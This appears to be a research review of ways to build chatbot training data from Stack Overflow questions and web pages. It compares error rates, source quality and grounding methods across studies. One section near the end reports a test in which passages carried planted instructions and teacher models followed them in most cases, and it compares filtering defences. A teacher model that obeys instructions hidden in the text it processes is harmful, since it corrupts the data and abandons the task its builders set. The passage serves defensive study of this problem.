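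The 52% figure doesn't carry over directly to Baize, because ChatGPT's answers in the study averaged 266 tokens, while those in version 1 of Baize were much shorter and left less room for error. Shorter answers don't help much, however, if the teacher model has misunderstood the question.

### How far the problem has shrunk

The closest recent measurement is *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), which tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Stack Overflow questions about particular software projects. Judge models gave their answers average scores of 6.94 and 6.67, where higher is better. These scores can't be converted into an error rate, and they depend heavily on the judge; Claude's answers scored 5.88 when Claude judged them and 7.21 when GPT-4o did. Both models did worse on questions posted after their training data ended. Kabir and colleagues found the same gap between old and new questions.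 *Beyond Code Snippets* suggests that much of the models' success on older questions comes from having already seen the questions and answers.

*How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) tested models on 71 Python questions from StackUnseen, a benchmark of recent Stack Overflow questions introduced in *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024). Only 1.2% of cases involved an unknown software library, so made-up libraries now seem rare. Models can still choose the wrong library or misuse the right one, and these mistakes are harder to detect automatically.

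Models do less well on tests of detailed knowledge. On the short factual programming questions in *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), GPT-4o averaged 50.7 and OpenAI's later o3 averaged 62.1. Questions from real code reviews were harder still. Bryn Mawr's *A Benchmark for AI Coding Assistants* describes a test of 20 models on 15 such questions, and *RubberDuckBench* (2026) reports that the best models earned full credit in every trial on at most two of them.

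None of these tests repeats the sentence-by-sentence count, so there is no current figure to compare with the 52%. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest teachers of late 2026 are much better, so the true rate for ordinary questions is probably well below 52%. This is less certain for questions about new or obscure software.

### Which questions trained the best students

Even with a good teacher model, some questions make better training material than others. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OpenThoughts* for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. They compared 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions. They built 31,600 examples from each source, repeating questions if the source was too small. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote every response, even if the source already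 had an answer. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks.

| Source of questions | Field | Average on all benchmarks | Average in that field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Golf (Stack Exchange) | Code | 38.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenCodeReasoning | Code | 38.4 | 27.5 |
| Code Review (Stack Exchange) | Code | 33.4 | 13.5 |
| Stack Overflow | Code | 30.3 | 8.5 |
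| Stack Overflow, curated set | Code | 27.6 | 5.9 |
| Physics (Stack Exchange) | Science | 34.3 | 43.2 |
| Organic chemistry textbooks | Science | 34.0 | 45.3 |
| Questions generated from Wikipedia science articles | Science | 29.1 | 37.5 |
| Biology (Stack Exchange) | Science | 25.1 | 34.8 |

Stack Exchange sites ranked both first and near last as sources of questions. Code Golf, where people try to solve puzzles in as few characters as possible, had the best overall average of any coding source. Stack Overflow ranked 23rd of 27, and the curated set of its questions ranked 25th. Among the science sources, Physics ranked first and Biology 12th of 14. Human authorship alone doesn't make a question useful, and Guha and colleagues found no consistent advantage for human-written questions over synthetic ones.

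The benchmarks explain some of this ranking. The coding tests are contest problems, which are more like Code Golf puzzles than a question about a broken web form. One of the two science tests comes from India's engineering entrance exam, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics but no biology. So the results show that Stack Overflow questions are poor training data for programming contests, but not whether they are also poor for a model that helps programmers with everyday problems, which was closer to Baize's purpose.

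Guha and colleagues also tested whether mixing sources helped. They took equal shares from the best one, two, four, eight or 16 sources in each field and kept the total at 31,600.

| Number of sources | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 31.1 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 33.8 | 30.8 |

These are averages over all eight benchmarks. One or two sources did best in every field, and Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than the diversity gained by mixing sources.

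That is good advice for choosing sources, but weaker evidence about diversity itself, because each larger mix also adds sources that had scored worse on their own. The 16 best coding sources averaged 35.3 individually and their mix scored 36.4, so combining them did no visible harm beyond that of including weaker sources. In mathematics, the individual average was 34.6 and the mix scored 33.8. The scores also contain some noise. Code Golf alone scored 38.8 in the first experiment and the best single coding source scored 39.9 in the second, although by the paper's ranking they should be the same source. A cleaner test would mix sources that had all scored equally well.

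Removing exact duplicates also had mixed effects. It raised the mathematics students' average from 38.3 to 41.7 with one response per question, but made almost no difference in code with four responses per question (41.3 against 41.2).

### The site's answer or the teacher's

A builder who takes a question from Stack Overflow can often take an answer too, if the licence permits it. In the 2024 study, the 12 programmers rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's answers 3.21. The study used GPT-3.5, and a current teacher model would probably close much of the gap.

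The accepted answer isn't always the best one, since an asker may accept the first thing that works. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) asked people in IT-related jobs to choose the best of the competing answers from the text alone. Their choice matched the site's 66% of the time. The mismatches aren't necessarily errors, because a question can have several good answers, but the accepted mark is only a rough guide to quality.

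Many questions also have no accepted answer. Da Silva and colleagues found that 32% of the questions from the five months before ChatGPT's release had one, and 27% of those from the five months after. Some of the others will have gained one later. A builder who required accepted answers would have had to discard about two-thirds of these questions, although all of them could be used as seeds.

Answers can also become wrong over time. In Python 2, a programmer could print text without starting a new line by putting a comma at the end of the command. Python 3 requires `end=""` instead. A student model trained on an old accepted answer will learn the comma, whereas a current teacher model given only the question will probably produce the modern method. If the question mentions Python 2, the teacher may well produce the old method too.

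Human answers vary more in length than ChatGPT's. Those that Kabir and colleagues collected averaged 214 tokens with a standard deviation of 246, while ChatGPT's averaged 266 with a standard deviation of 88. The human answers were also less formal and warned more often about side effects. Such warnings are worth teaching to a chatbot, but a two-line reply that satisfied one expert may be a poor example for a chatbot that has to explain things to beginners.

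Human answers are also less useful for training reasoning models because they rarely include all the steps. Guha and colleagues searched a large web crawl for text like DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, and even the closest matches they examined didn't resemble it. A builder who wants such reasoning therefore has to get it from a teacher model, but could still check the result against a human answer.

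Neither Xu and colleagues nor Guha and colleagues trained one student on the human answers and another on the teacher's answers to the same questions, so their results don't show which works better. A builder could also use both by having the teacher write its answer with the accepted one in the prompt. The teacher's answer would then be grounded, keeping a fix that worked for somebody while adding the missing explanation. MedQuAD's official health answers would have been a natural place to try this.

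## Web pages as the source of instructions and answers

An accepted answer on Stack Overflow already has a matching question, but most web pages don't. WebInstruct, a method that Jiang and colleagues compare with their own, extracts questions and answers from the pages that have them, which leaves most of the web unused. To use an ordinary page, a builder needs a model to write the request and has to decide how much of the answer should come from the page. Existing methods take anywhere from probably none of the answer to all of it from the page.

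An invented passage from a gardening blog will help to show the difference:

> 20% off loppers this week! Readers keep asking me whether the grey crust on their apple trees is killing the trees. It isn't. The crust is lichen, which has no roots and takes nothing from the tree. It needs light, so you see more of it on a tree that is already losing its leaves. I scrubbed one of my trees clean in 2019 and left the one next to it alone. The scrubbed tree lost some bark and gave no more apples than before.

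The advice is sound, but it comes with an advert and a personal story, as advice on the web often does.

### Pages that only suggest the request

SynthQuestions, the dataset that Zhu and colleagues built from the requests of imagined users, contains a million requests with answers.

Zhu and colleagues first prepared examples of what leads people to ask things. They took 1.92 million conversations from seven existing datasets and removed incomplete, non-English and near-duplicate ones, leaving 690,000. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then checked each opening request against seven criteria, such as whether it calls for a specific output and whether it involves several levels of reasoning. About 29,000 requests met all seven. The researchers call these "human instructions", although ChatGPT wrote the user's side of the conversations in one of the datasets, UltraChat.

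For each of the 29,000 requests, the researchers searched Google for the key concepts and kept the top result. The model then described a user who might have read that page and had a reason to make the request. The researchers wrote a few examples by hand to guide the model. In one, the page is an article about selling on Etsy, and the user is a shop owner who wants to advertise best-selling products but doesn't know where or how.

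They then ran the process in reverse on new pages. Most of these came from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and the rest were mathematics and code. They gave a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a page and some of the worked examples. The model described a user and a motive, listed the skills and knowledge a good answer would need, and then wrote the request.

For the gardening blog, the model might describe the owner of a small orchard who has noticed lichen and thin foliage. The request could be: "I have 12 old apple trees with a lot of lichen, and four of them are losing leaves early. Draw up a one-year plan to find the cause and decide which trees to replace." A typical answer would cover soil tests, fungal diseases and pruning, none of which appear in the post.

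Zhu and colleagues also applied the seven criteria to the new requests and discarded those that met fewer than three, which was less than 1% of them. They then sorted the rest by topic and kept the highest-scoring requests in each topic.

Zhu and colleagues explain in detail how they generated the requests in SynthQuestions but not how they generated the answers. The answering model probably didn't see the source page, because the prompt for writing requests requires each one to be self-contained and answerable without other resources, and tells the model to copy in any excerpt the request needs. These rules would make little sense if the answering model also had the page. In a later experiment, they sampled five answers per request from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and again they don't mention giving it the pages. It is safest to assume that SynthQuestions used web pages only to generate the requests.

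The page might not have helped much anyway, because they also told the model to avoid requests that only need copying or extraction. One of their sample pages is a note from a new employee at a creative agency, thanking colleagues for a warm welcome and looking forward to ping pong. It led to a request for practical steps to build a collaborative team culture. The note contains no such steps, so an answer couldn't be based on it.

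Other requests do depend on the page. Another sample is an advert for a home-care company in Connecticut. The request is for advice on adapting the company's basic cleaning package to an elderly relative's needs and budget, with a cost-benefit analysis, but it leaves out the package's contents and price. Without the page, a teacher model would have to reply that these details are missing or make them up. The rule about self-contained requests should have prevented this, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how often requests broke it.

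A safety classifier flagged 3.6% of the dataset, or 36,000 examples per million, as specialised advice, which covers sensitive medical, legal and financial matters. Zhu and colleagues think users need to judge such responses carefully. A person reading an answer can do this, but a student model learns from all of its training examples.

### Pages that the teacher reads before it finishes

Jiang and colleagues always give the teacher the page at some point while it is answering. Their method, WebR ("Web Reconstruction"), takes 70% of its pages from a general web crawl and 15% each from collections of mathematics and code. The teacher first writes a profile of the page's likely author, in up to 30 words, and then writes a request that suits this person. For the gardening blog, the profile might be "a hobby gardener who writes for beginners".

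Two-thirds of the pages become part of the request. The teacher writes an order for a new version of the text, with constraints on matters such as length, style or format. Half of the time, the order concerns only one part of the page. A program joins the order to the full page, and the teacher carries it out. The blog post might come with the order "Turn the advice about lichens into two tips for a leaflet, in a neutral tone", and the answer could be:

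> - Leave lichens alone. They take nothing from the tree.
> - Don't scrub them off, because you may damage the bark.

These tips come entirely from the page and leave out its advert and story. But the student has the page in its prompt during training, so it can learn to produce this answer without learning anything about lichens. Such examples probably teach a student to read, select and rewrite more than they teach it facts. This fits the tests by Jiang and colleagues, where examples of this kind mainly helped with reasoning and comprehension.

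The remaining third of the pages serve as raw material for the answer. The teacher writes a request to which the page, or part of it, would be a great answer. It drafts an answer without the page, then revises the draft with the page in the prompt. This order is clear from the cost estimate, where the draft prompt averages 91 tokens, the same as the request, and the revision prompt averages 1,155, enough for the request, the draft and the page.

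Suppose the request is "Do lichens harm apple trees, and should I remove them?" The draft might be "Lichens rarely harm trees. You can remove them with a soft brush and soapy water." The revised answer could be:

> Lichens don't harm apple trees, because they take nothing from the trees. They need light, so a lot of lichen can mean that a tree is losing its leaves for some other reason. You don't need to remove them, and scrubbing can damage the bark. If you still want to remove them, you can use a soft brush and soapy water.

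The last sentence comes from the teacher's memory, and nothing in the blog post supports it. Jiang and colleagues tell the teacher to improve the answer based on the page so that the result is "of high quality and factually correct". They don't tell it to keep only what the page supports, so it may leave the sentence in.

Drafts average 522 tokens and revised answers 591, which suggests that the teacher keeps quite a lot of each draft and adds more than it cuts. The revised answers are also longer than the pages, which average roughly 490 tokens, judging by prompt lengths. Some of the extra length may be wordier phrasing, but some is probably material from the teacher's memory.

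Jiang and colleagues have the teacher write a draft from memory first because a model answering that way writes in the style of a chatbot. The revision can then add the page's information without its asides. Even with the extra calls, 100,000 examples from the two branches together cost only about $39 with GPT-4o-mini as the teacher.

### Texts rewritten as a request and an answer

In the earlier *DoG-Instruct*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) stayed closer to the source text. They trained a model, which they call an instruction wrapper, to pick out the useful parts of a human-written text and turn them into a request and an answer in one step.

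To train the wrapper, Chen and colleagues needed texts paired with good requests and answers, and GPT-4 produced these in two ways. For 306 examples, it received a real text and wrote the request and answer from it, guided by 30 examples that the researchers had written for each type of source. These 306 examples prepared the wrapper for real writing, but the researchers doubted that a few dozen handmade examples would lead to varied requests.

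So they made nearly 3,000 more examples in reverse. They took request-and-answer pairs from existing instruction data such as Alpaca and had GPT-4 merge each pair into one continuous text, adding content where necessary. For example, a request for tips on sleeping better and the list that answers it might become a short article about sleep. They then trained the wrapper to recover the original pair from the merged text.

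Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on these examples and ran it on 20,000 passages of 500 to 1,000 tokens. The passages came from sources such as Wikipedia, wikiHow, court opinions and scientific papers. To remove answers that strayed from the text, a program calculated an overlap score:

overlap = different words that the answer shares with the passage ÷ different words in the answer

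It did the same for the request and discarded the example if the lower score fell below a threshold. That left 12,426 examples, about three-quarters of them from Wikipedia and wikiHow. Depending on the source, on average, 94% to 98% of the words in an answer also appear in its passage.

This filter can catch an answer that adds new material, but it doesn't check how the words fit together. "Lichens need roots" contradicts the gardening post but has 100% overlap with it, because the post contains all three words.

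The wrapper also can't handle very long documents, and it produces only one request per text, so a detailed article and a thin one contribute equally to the dataset.

### Whole passages as answers

Instruction backtranslation takes the entire answer from the source, and a model writes only the request. Li and colleagues used this method, as did Köksal and colleagues in 2023 for a dataset called LongForm. It is attractive because the model can't add its own mistakes to the answer.

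However, text that works well on a web page can make a bad answer. If the request for the gardening post is "Do lichens harm apple trees?", the answer begins with an offer on loppers. A student model trained on many such pages will learn to include adverts in some of its answers about trees.

Much irrelevant text is harder to remove than an obvious advert. Chen and colleagues give the example of a text about research on aliens, in which some sentences are there only to create a tense atmosphere. These sentences don't belong in an answer, but they are related to the topic, so they are hard to separate from the useful parts with simple preprocessing.

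The author's voice also causes problems. Chen and colleagues point out that web authors often write subjectively, while users expect an assistant to be objective. Copying the author's voice can also make an answer false. A student model trained on the gardening post would learn to generate the claim that it scrubbed one of its apple trees in 2019, which is true only of the blogger.

A builder can instead try to make the request fit the text. "Write a chatty blog post about lichens on apple trees, with a special offer at the top and a story from your own garden" suits the passage much better. In the part of WebR that resembles backtranslation, Jiang and colleagues tell the teacher to specify the text's style, format and structure in the request. But few people want a chatbot to write that lichen post, and the student still gets no practice at answering a plain question. Both research groups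 found that students trained on unedited passages were much weaker than those trained on rewritten ones.

### A small check for factual errors

If human-written text keeps errors out, datasets built on it should contain fewer of them. Chen and colleagues tested this by manually checking 50 examples from each dataset. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a factual error, and they required the annotator to search the web for evidence and compare it with the answer. They also recorded whether each answer followed its request and whether the request and answer were fluent.

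| Dataset | Where the answers come from | Factual errors | Follows the request | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | GPT-4's memory | 22% | 94% | 92% |
| Evol-Instruct | GPT-3.5's memory | 18% | 94% | 94% |
| LongForm | Human-written text | 14% | 76% | 84% |
| Humpback (unofficial copy) | Human-written text | 12% | 48% | 62% |
| DoG-Instruct | Text rewritten by the wrapper | 12% | 96% | 96% |

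Li and colleagues made the Humpback dataset by instruction backtranslation. They had not yet released it, so Chen and colleagues used someone else's reproduction. The reproduction's poor scores for relevance and fluency may understate the original's quality.

All three datasets that use human-written text had fewer errors than the two that rely on a model's memory, but the samples are small. The 22% for Alpaca-GPT-4 is eleven answers out of 50, and the 12% for DoG-Instruct is six, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Pooling the datasets gives 19 errors in 150 answers from human-written text (13%) and 20 in 100 from memory (20%). The difference is in the expected direction but could still be due to chance.

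The check also took only about eight hours for 300 examples, including 50 from the wrapper's own training set, or less than two minutes each. The answers in DoG-Instruct average 310 tokens, and nobody can verify every statement in a text of that length in two minutes, so the true error rates are probably higher for all the datasets.

DoG-Instruct and Humpback tied at six each, which is no evidence that rewriting adds errors, but counts this small can't rule it out. The check also doesn't separate errors in the source from errors the wrapper introduced. The result for relevance is stronger, as 48 of 50 answers from the wrapper followed the request, compared with 24 of Humpback's unedited passages.

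In the wrapper's training examples, 20% of the answers had errors. Chen and colleagues had expected this not to matter, since the wrapper only had to learn to change a text's style and would later work on real documents. The lower error rate in its output fits that expectation, but the difference is only four answers.

### Real questions answered with excerpts

The page's wording causes less trouble if the request calls for exactly the passage the answer will quote. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) look for such requests among questions people have already asked. Their dataset has more than a billion request-answer pairs, enough to pretrain a model on these alone instead of adding them in a short final stage.

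The pipeline started with about 21.5 million queries, mainly from Stack Exchange (10.6 million), Reddit (7.5 million) and GooAQ, a collection of questions from search engines (3 million). About 18 million of these became templates. A model replaced the specific parts of each query with a description of what could go there, as in "what effects does (a medical or psychological condition) have?" It also described the kind of document that could both fill the gaps and answer the question.

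Running a large model on 18 million queries would be too expensive, so Patel and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B convert about 50,000 of them and trained a one-billion-parameter model on the results to convert the rest. In the later steps, they again used a large model to produce examples and a small one to do most of the processing.

An embedding model matches templates with pages by comparing the pages with the templates' descriptions. A general-purpose embedding model mostly finds texts on the same subject, so it might match "do lichens harm trees?" with an announcement of a lichen exhibition, which doesn't answer the question. Patel and colleagues therefore had the large model judge whether pages and templates fitted, then trained the embedding model to move the vectors of fitting pairs together and push the others apart. A template becomes a candidate for a page if their cosine similarity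 is above 0.865, a threshold the researchers chose by hand.

A long page may cover several subjects, and a single vector would blur them. The system therefore calculates six vectors per page. One averages the whole page, and the other five each concentrate on one region. For a page of T tokens, the vector for region k, from 1 to 5, gives the token at position t a weight proportional to

exp(−½ ((t − kT/6) / 0.05T)²)

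On a page of 600 tokens, the regions centre on tokens 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. A token 30 positions from the centre has 61% of the central token's weight, and one 90 positions away has about 1%. Each region's vector thus reflects a short stretch of text and can retrieve a template for it. This seems to work very well, as the position of the excerpts in the finished answers correlates at 0.99 with the region that retrieved the template. Most excerpts lie between 19% and 71% of the way through the page, so menus at the top and notices at the bottom should rarely appear in the answers.

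The program randomly draws six templates for each page from the candidates. It weights the draw so that simple and complicated templates are about as common as they are in real conversations with chatbots.

A model with three billion parameters then receives the page and a template. It fills in the template's gaps and writes an answer, or returns nothing if the two don't match. To quote a passage, the model writes only an opening tag, the first few words, a mark for the missing middle, the last few words and a closing tag. A program copies the rest from the page. This saves a great deal of computation and keeps new wording mistakes out of the copied part. The model may rephrase the excerpt slightly or add a few words at the start so that the answer addresses the question directly.

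For the gardening blog, the template "does (an organism) harm (a type of plant)?" could become "do lichens harm apple trees?", with this answer:

> No, they don't harm apple trees. Lichens have no roots and take nothing from the tree. They just need light, which is why you see more of them on a tree that is already losing its leaves.

The excerpt makes up 31 of the 37 words (84%), and the model generated only the few words before and after it. The blogger's point that lichens take nothing from the tree also appears in both WebR answers, but there the teacher had to restate it and could have introduced an error. The SynthQuestions plan for the orchard contains the point only if the teacher had learned it in training.

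Patel and colleagues required excerpts to make up at least 80% of each answer in the roughly 100,000 examples used to train the small model. They don't report the share for the billion answers the model then generated, so some answers in the finished dataset may fall below 80%.

They prefer excerpts for accuracy as well as cost, because training on generated text can amplify the biases and errors of the model that wrote it. Their requests also make sense without the source text, unlike many questions in the earlier datasets they compare with their own. For example, a student can't learn much from "What club does Helen like?" without the story about Helen.

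In the last step, a judge model scores each pair from 1 (the answer is irrelevant) to 5 (the answer addresses the query and contains nothing vague, repetitive or extraneous). Only pairs that score at least 4 stay in the dataset. Patel and colleagues report that this filter also removes badly filled templates and answers with no basis in the page. But the scale measures relevance, so a relevant excerpt can pass even if it is false.

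A correct excerpt can be a poor answer too. One published sample uses a message from a mailing list for people with insulin pumps, who are arguing about how often to floss. The request is "what effects does diabetes have?", and the answer lists gum disease, a dry mouth and tooth decay, with the misspelling "xerosomia" copied from the message. Diabetes can have these effects, but the answer omits that it can also damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The template was much broader than the page, and neither the matching nor the judge detected the mismatch.

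Excerpts still carry the author's voice. In a sample about building a web server, the answer includes "let's install the required dependancies for our application", copied from a tutorial. Backtranslation has the same weakness, but excerpts have it to a lesser degree because the model selects a passage instead of using the whole text.

Relying on excerpts also limits the kinds of requests the data can include. By an automatic count, only about 6% of the pairs set a task, such as writing a critique, and the rest are questions whose answers can be found in a passage. Zhu and colleagues instead told their model to avoid extraction. A builder who wants demanding requests will often have to let a model write the answer, since few web pages contain a finished response to a request as specific as a plan for somebody's orchard.

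The matching also changed the mix of sources. Stack Exchange's share fell from about half of the original queries to at most 1% of the finished requests, while GooAQ's rose from 14% to about half. This is probably because Stack Exchange questions tend to be long and specific, while people type short, general questions into search engines. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that complicated templates are hard to match and fill. Only 0.25% of the finished requests concern code, so the millions of Stack Exchange questions added little of the variety that makes such sites attractive as a source.

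### Answers that need several pages

Many good questions need facts from more than one page. *GCIG* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds its examples from several documents at once. It first turns the documents into a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relationships between them. A language model then selects parts of this graph, along with the matching text, that seem factual and complement each other. The system generates questions from these parts and answers each one step by step, following the links in the graph and combining the evidence.

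For example, one page might state that some lichens contain cyanobacteria, and another that many cyanobacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use. A model can combine these facts to answer "How can a lichen enrich poor soil?", which neither page answers alone. But the model has to write the connection itself, so it can make a mistake even when both pages are correct. It might write that all lichens add nitrogen to the soil, which neither page supports.

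## Errors between the source page and the training example

Including the source page in the prompt gives the teacher model something better than its memory to write from, but the answer can still be wrong. Suppose a gardener writes that he scrubbed the lichens off one apple tree and got no more apples than before. If the teacher turns this into "Scrubbing with soapy water doesn't improve the harvest", it has added the soap and generalized from one tree to all trees. And if the gardener is wrong about lichens, an answer faithful to the page repeats his mistake.

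### Claims the page doesn't contain

EntiGraph expands a small collection of texts into a large one. A teacher model lists the people, things and ideas in a document, then describes how two or three of them are related in that document. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, used GPT-4 Turbo to expand 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens) into 455 million tokens. The output is prose for further pretraining rather than requests and answers, but the teacher's task is similar to writing a grounded answer.

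Yang and coauthors labelled 150 random sentences by hand to check the new text against its sources. They marked 53.2% as subjective and found that the source article supported 94.4% of the rest (95% interval: 88.9% to 98.6%), which leaves about four unsupported sentences out of 70.

This is a good result, though the sample is small, the researchers evaluated their own work, and more than half of the sentences were exempt. Yang calls the 94.4% a "factuality rate", but it measures how often the source supports a checkable sentence. Some of the sources are science fiction, so a supported sentence may not be true of the real world. Even a low error rate adds up in long answers. If each checkable sentence had an independent 5.6% chance of being unsupported, an answer with ten of them would have a 44% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. Errors probably cluster, which would make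 the real figure lower.

An earlier paper on EntiGraph, *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), reported that an informal check of a few books found no false text. It warned that the teacher might make more errors with harder material such as research papers.

Errors seem more common when the training example follows its source less closely. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) trains a model to write new documents related to existing ones. In samples of 10,000 documents, 1.8% of the real ones contained factual errors, compared with 15.1% of the synthetic ones from a smaller run and 8.7% from a larger run.

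The request can also lack support in the source passage. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a model reads a passage, writes a request about it and then answers from the same passage. The prompts call for five kinds of request: a factual question, a summary, a conversion into a format such as JSON, a practical use of the material or a creative discussion. The passages came from a machine-learning paper on a method called Cartridges, the LongHealth collection of clinical documents on ten patients, and 16 research papers from the QASPER collection. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, then looked for the words in the passage that each request depended on.

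| Model writing the requests | Source | Supported | Unsupported | Unfilled template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Cartridges paper | 70.9% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | LongHealth | 74.7% | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | QASPER | 94.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Cartridges paper | 86.8% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | LongHealth | 88.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | QASPER | 95.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

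An unfilled template is a request that still contains a placeholder, such as "subsection", where a real name should be. The rows don't add up to 100%, probably because the judge failed to process some cases.

The judge checked only whether each request had a basis in the passage, so these percentages don't measure whether the answers were true. An unfounded request is still a problem, because the teacher has to either decline or make something up. Qwen3-32B also judged its own requests in half of the table, but the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand and with GPT-5.5.

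When the source was a bare table, more varied prompts mostly produced more unsupported requests. Alimaskina and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a table of 60 rows and 10 columns and generated 5,000 requests with each kind of prompt. The table supported 99.5% of the factual questions, which together covered 504 of its 600 cells. But the judge found no support for 48% of the summary requests, 63% of the conversion requests, 56% of the requests for practical uses and 90% of the creative requests. A bare table has no sections to summarise and few ideas to discuss, so the model tended to invent them.

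A training example can also mislead when its answer is true and supported. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model from the Russian company Yandex, describes a training question in Russian that could mean how many eggs a crow lays, how long it sits on them or when it breeds. Using retrieved pages, a model answered that a hooded crow lays 4–6 eggs between late March and May. When the researchers later asked the trained model, in similar words, how long crows incubate their eggs, it answered that a crow lays 4–6 eggs. Rewriting the training pairs in more varied styles and contexts removed the problem in the cases they tested.

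### Lost qualifications

Scientists and doctors use words such as "may" and "suggests" to show how sure they are, and rewriting can easily remove these words. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased the text or adapted it for newspaper readers or patients. A judge model then compared each original with its rewrite, both unlabeled, and picked the one that sounded more certain.

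On average over these tasks, the best model changed the level of certainty in 30% of its rewrites and the worst in 49%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One paraphrase gave a lung disease as the cause of a finding, when the radiologist had named it as one possible explanation. People often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, but the judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

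Errors can build up when a text is rewritten several times. Claude 4.5 Haiku made medical sentences more certain in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Prompts that warned against this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Models can also widen a claim without making it sound more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether results about a particular group had become general statements, past-tense results had shifted to the present tense, or findings had become recommendations. When models and experts summarized the same medical articles, the odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

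Some broad conclusions may be justified, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check which ones were. The Claude models they tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the problem isn't inevitable. But telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, so builders who rely on a line in the prompt asking for factually correct answers may be making the problem worse.

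Changing the temperature may not help either. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero, while Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable word, as temperature zero does, made changes in certainty more common. Neither study examined training data, but teacher models do the same kinds of rewriting when they turn pages into answers.

### The same passages again and again

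An accurate set of examples can still cover its source unevenly. In the self-study experiments, the requests eventually drew on 93–94% of the Cartridges paper, 76–86% of LongHealth and 78–82% of the QASPER papers. Most of this coverage came early, and later requests mainly reused the same passages. Even with a single kind of prompt, many passages supported five or more requests while others supported none.

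Different prompts also favoured the same passages. For each pair of prompts, Alimaskina and colleagues divided the amount of text both used by the amount at least one used. This ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.68 for the Cartridges paper and between about 0.39 and 0.46 for the other two collections.

Some overlap is unavoidable when each prompt covers much of the text. But if each prompt's coverage were independent of the others', an overlap of 0.4 would mean that each covered about 57% of the text and all five together covered about 98.5%. In the two larger collections, all five together covered at most 86%, so the prompts seem to have missed the same parts.

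Appearance explains some of this. In one test, the researchers put a banner reading "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above a short, inconspicuous paragraph in each passage. The share of requests that drew on that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although its wording was the same. The offer on loppers at the top of the gardening blog might attract requests in the same way.

Leftover page markup had a much larger effect. Alimaskina and colleagues scattered copies of a fragment that looked like badly cleaned web code, with tags, invented identifiers and numbers. For several combinations of model and prompt, between 55% and 94% of the requests were about this fragment, and larger models were also affected. The test was harsh, since with 30 copies in a collection, more than half of the passages contained at least half of the fragment. But real websites can be just as repetitive, because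 a menu or cookie notice often appears on every page.

### Instructions inside a page

Some pages contain text that reads like an instruction to whoever is processing them. A teacher model should treat this text as part of the source, but it may follow the instruction instead, and the distorted answer then becomes training data. Alimaskina and colleagues tested this by adding 17 kinds of instruction to passages from the same three collections. An average of 88% of answers across six models followed the added text. Larger models were not reliably safer, and some were more likely to abandon their assigned task.

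The best defence in the study was to clean each passage before any model read it. A simple filter removed sentences and paragraphs that matched a list of suspicious words and patterns. This lowered the rate from 88% to 13% and kept nearly all ordinary text. A trained classifier lowered it to 22% but also removed 7% of the ordinary text. A language model that searched for the instructions lowered it only to 66%.

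The simple filter may work less well on the open web, where instructions can take forms its list doesn't cover. It could also remove useful text, for example from an article about computer security. This test would not reveal that problem because it used research papers and clinical documents. A builder still needs to check the finished answers for refusals, odd fixed phrases and other signs that the teacher followed the page instead of the request.

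### Pages that are wrong or out of date

Even Wikipedia, the source for many of these datasets, contains contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a tool that searches Wikipedia for evidence against a given fact. Out of 700 random facts from the English edition, CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those, or 3.3% of the 700, contradicted something else in Wikipedia. In one example, a table dates the creation of a French dukedom 23 years too early.

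The share of facts that contradict another is probably higher, since CLAIRE can miss some. The share of false facts is a separate measure, because one of two conflicting statements is often right, and a false statement counts as a contradiction only if something else in Wikipedia conflicts with it. Just over half of the contradictions in a larger set concerned numbers, and many of these were off by one, as when two articles give neighbouring years for the same event. A teacher is unlikely to notice an error like that.

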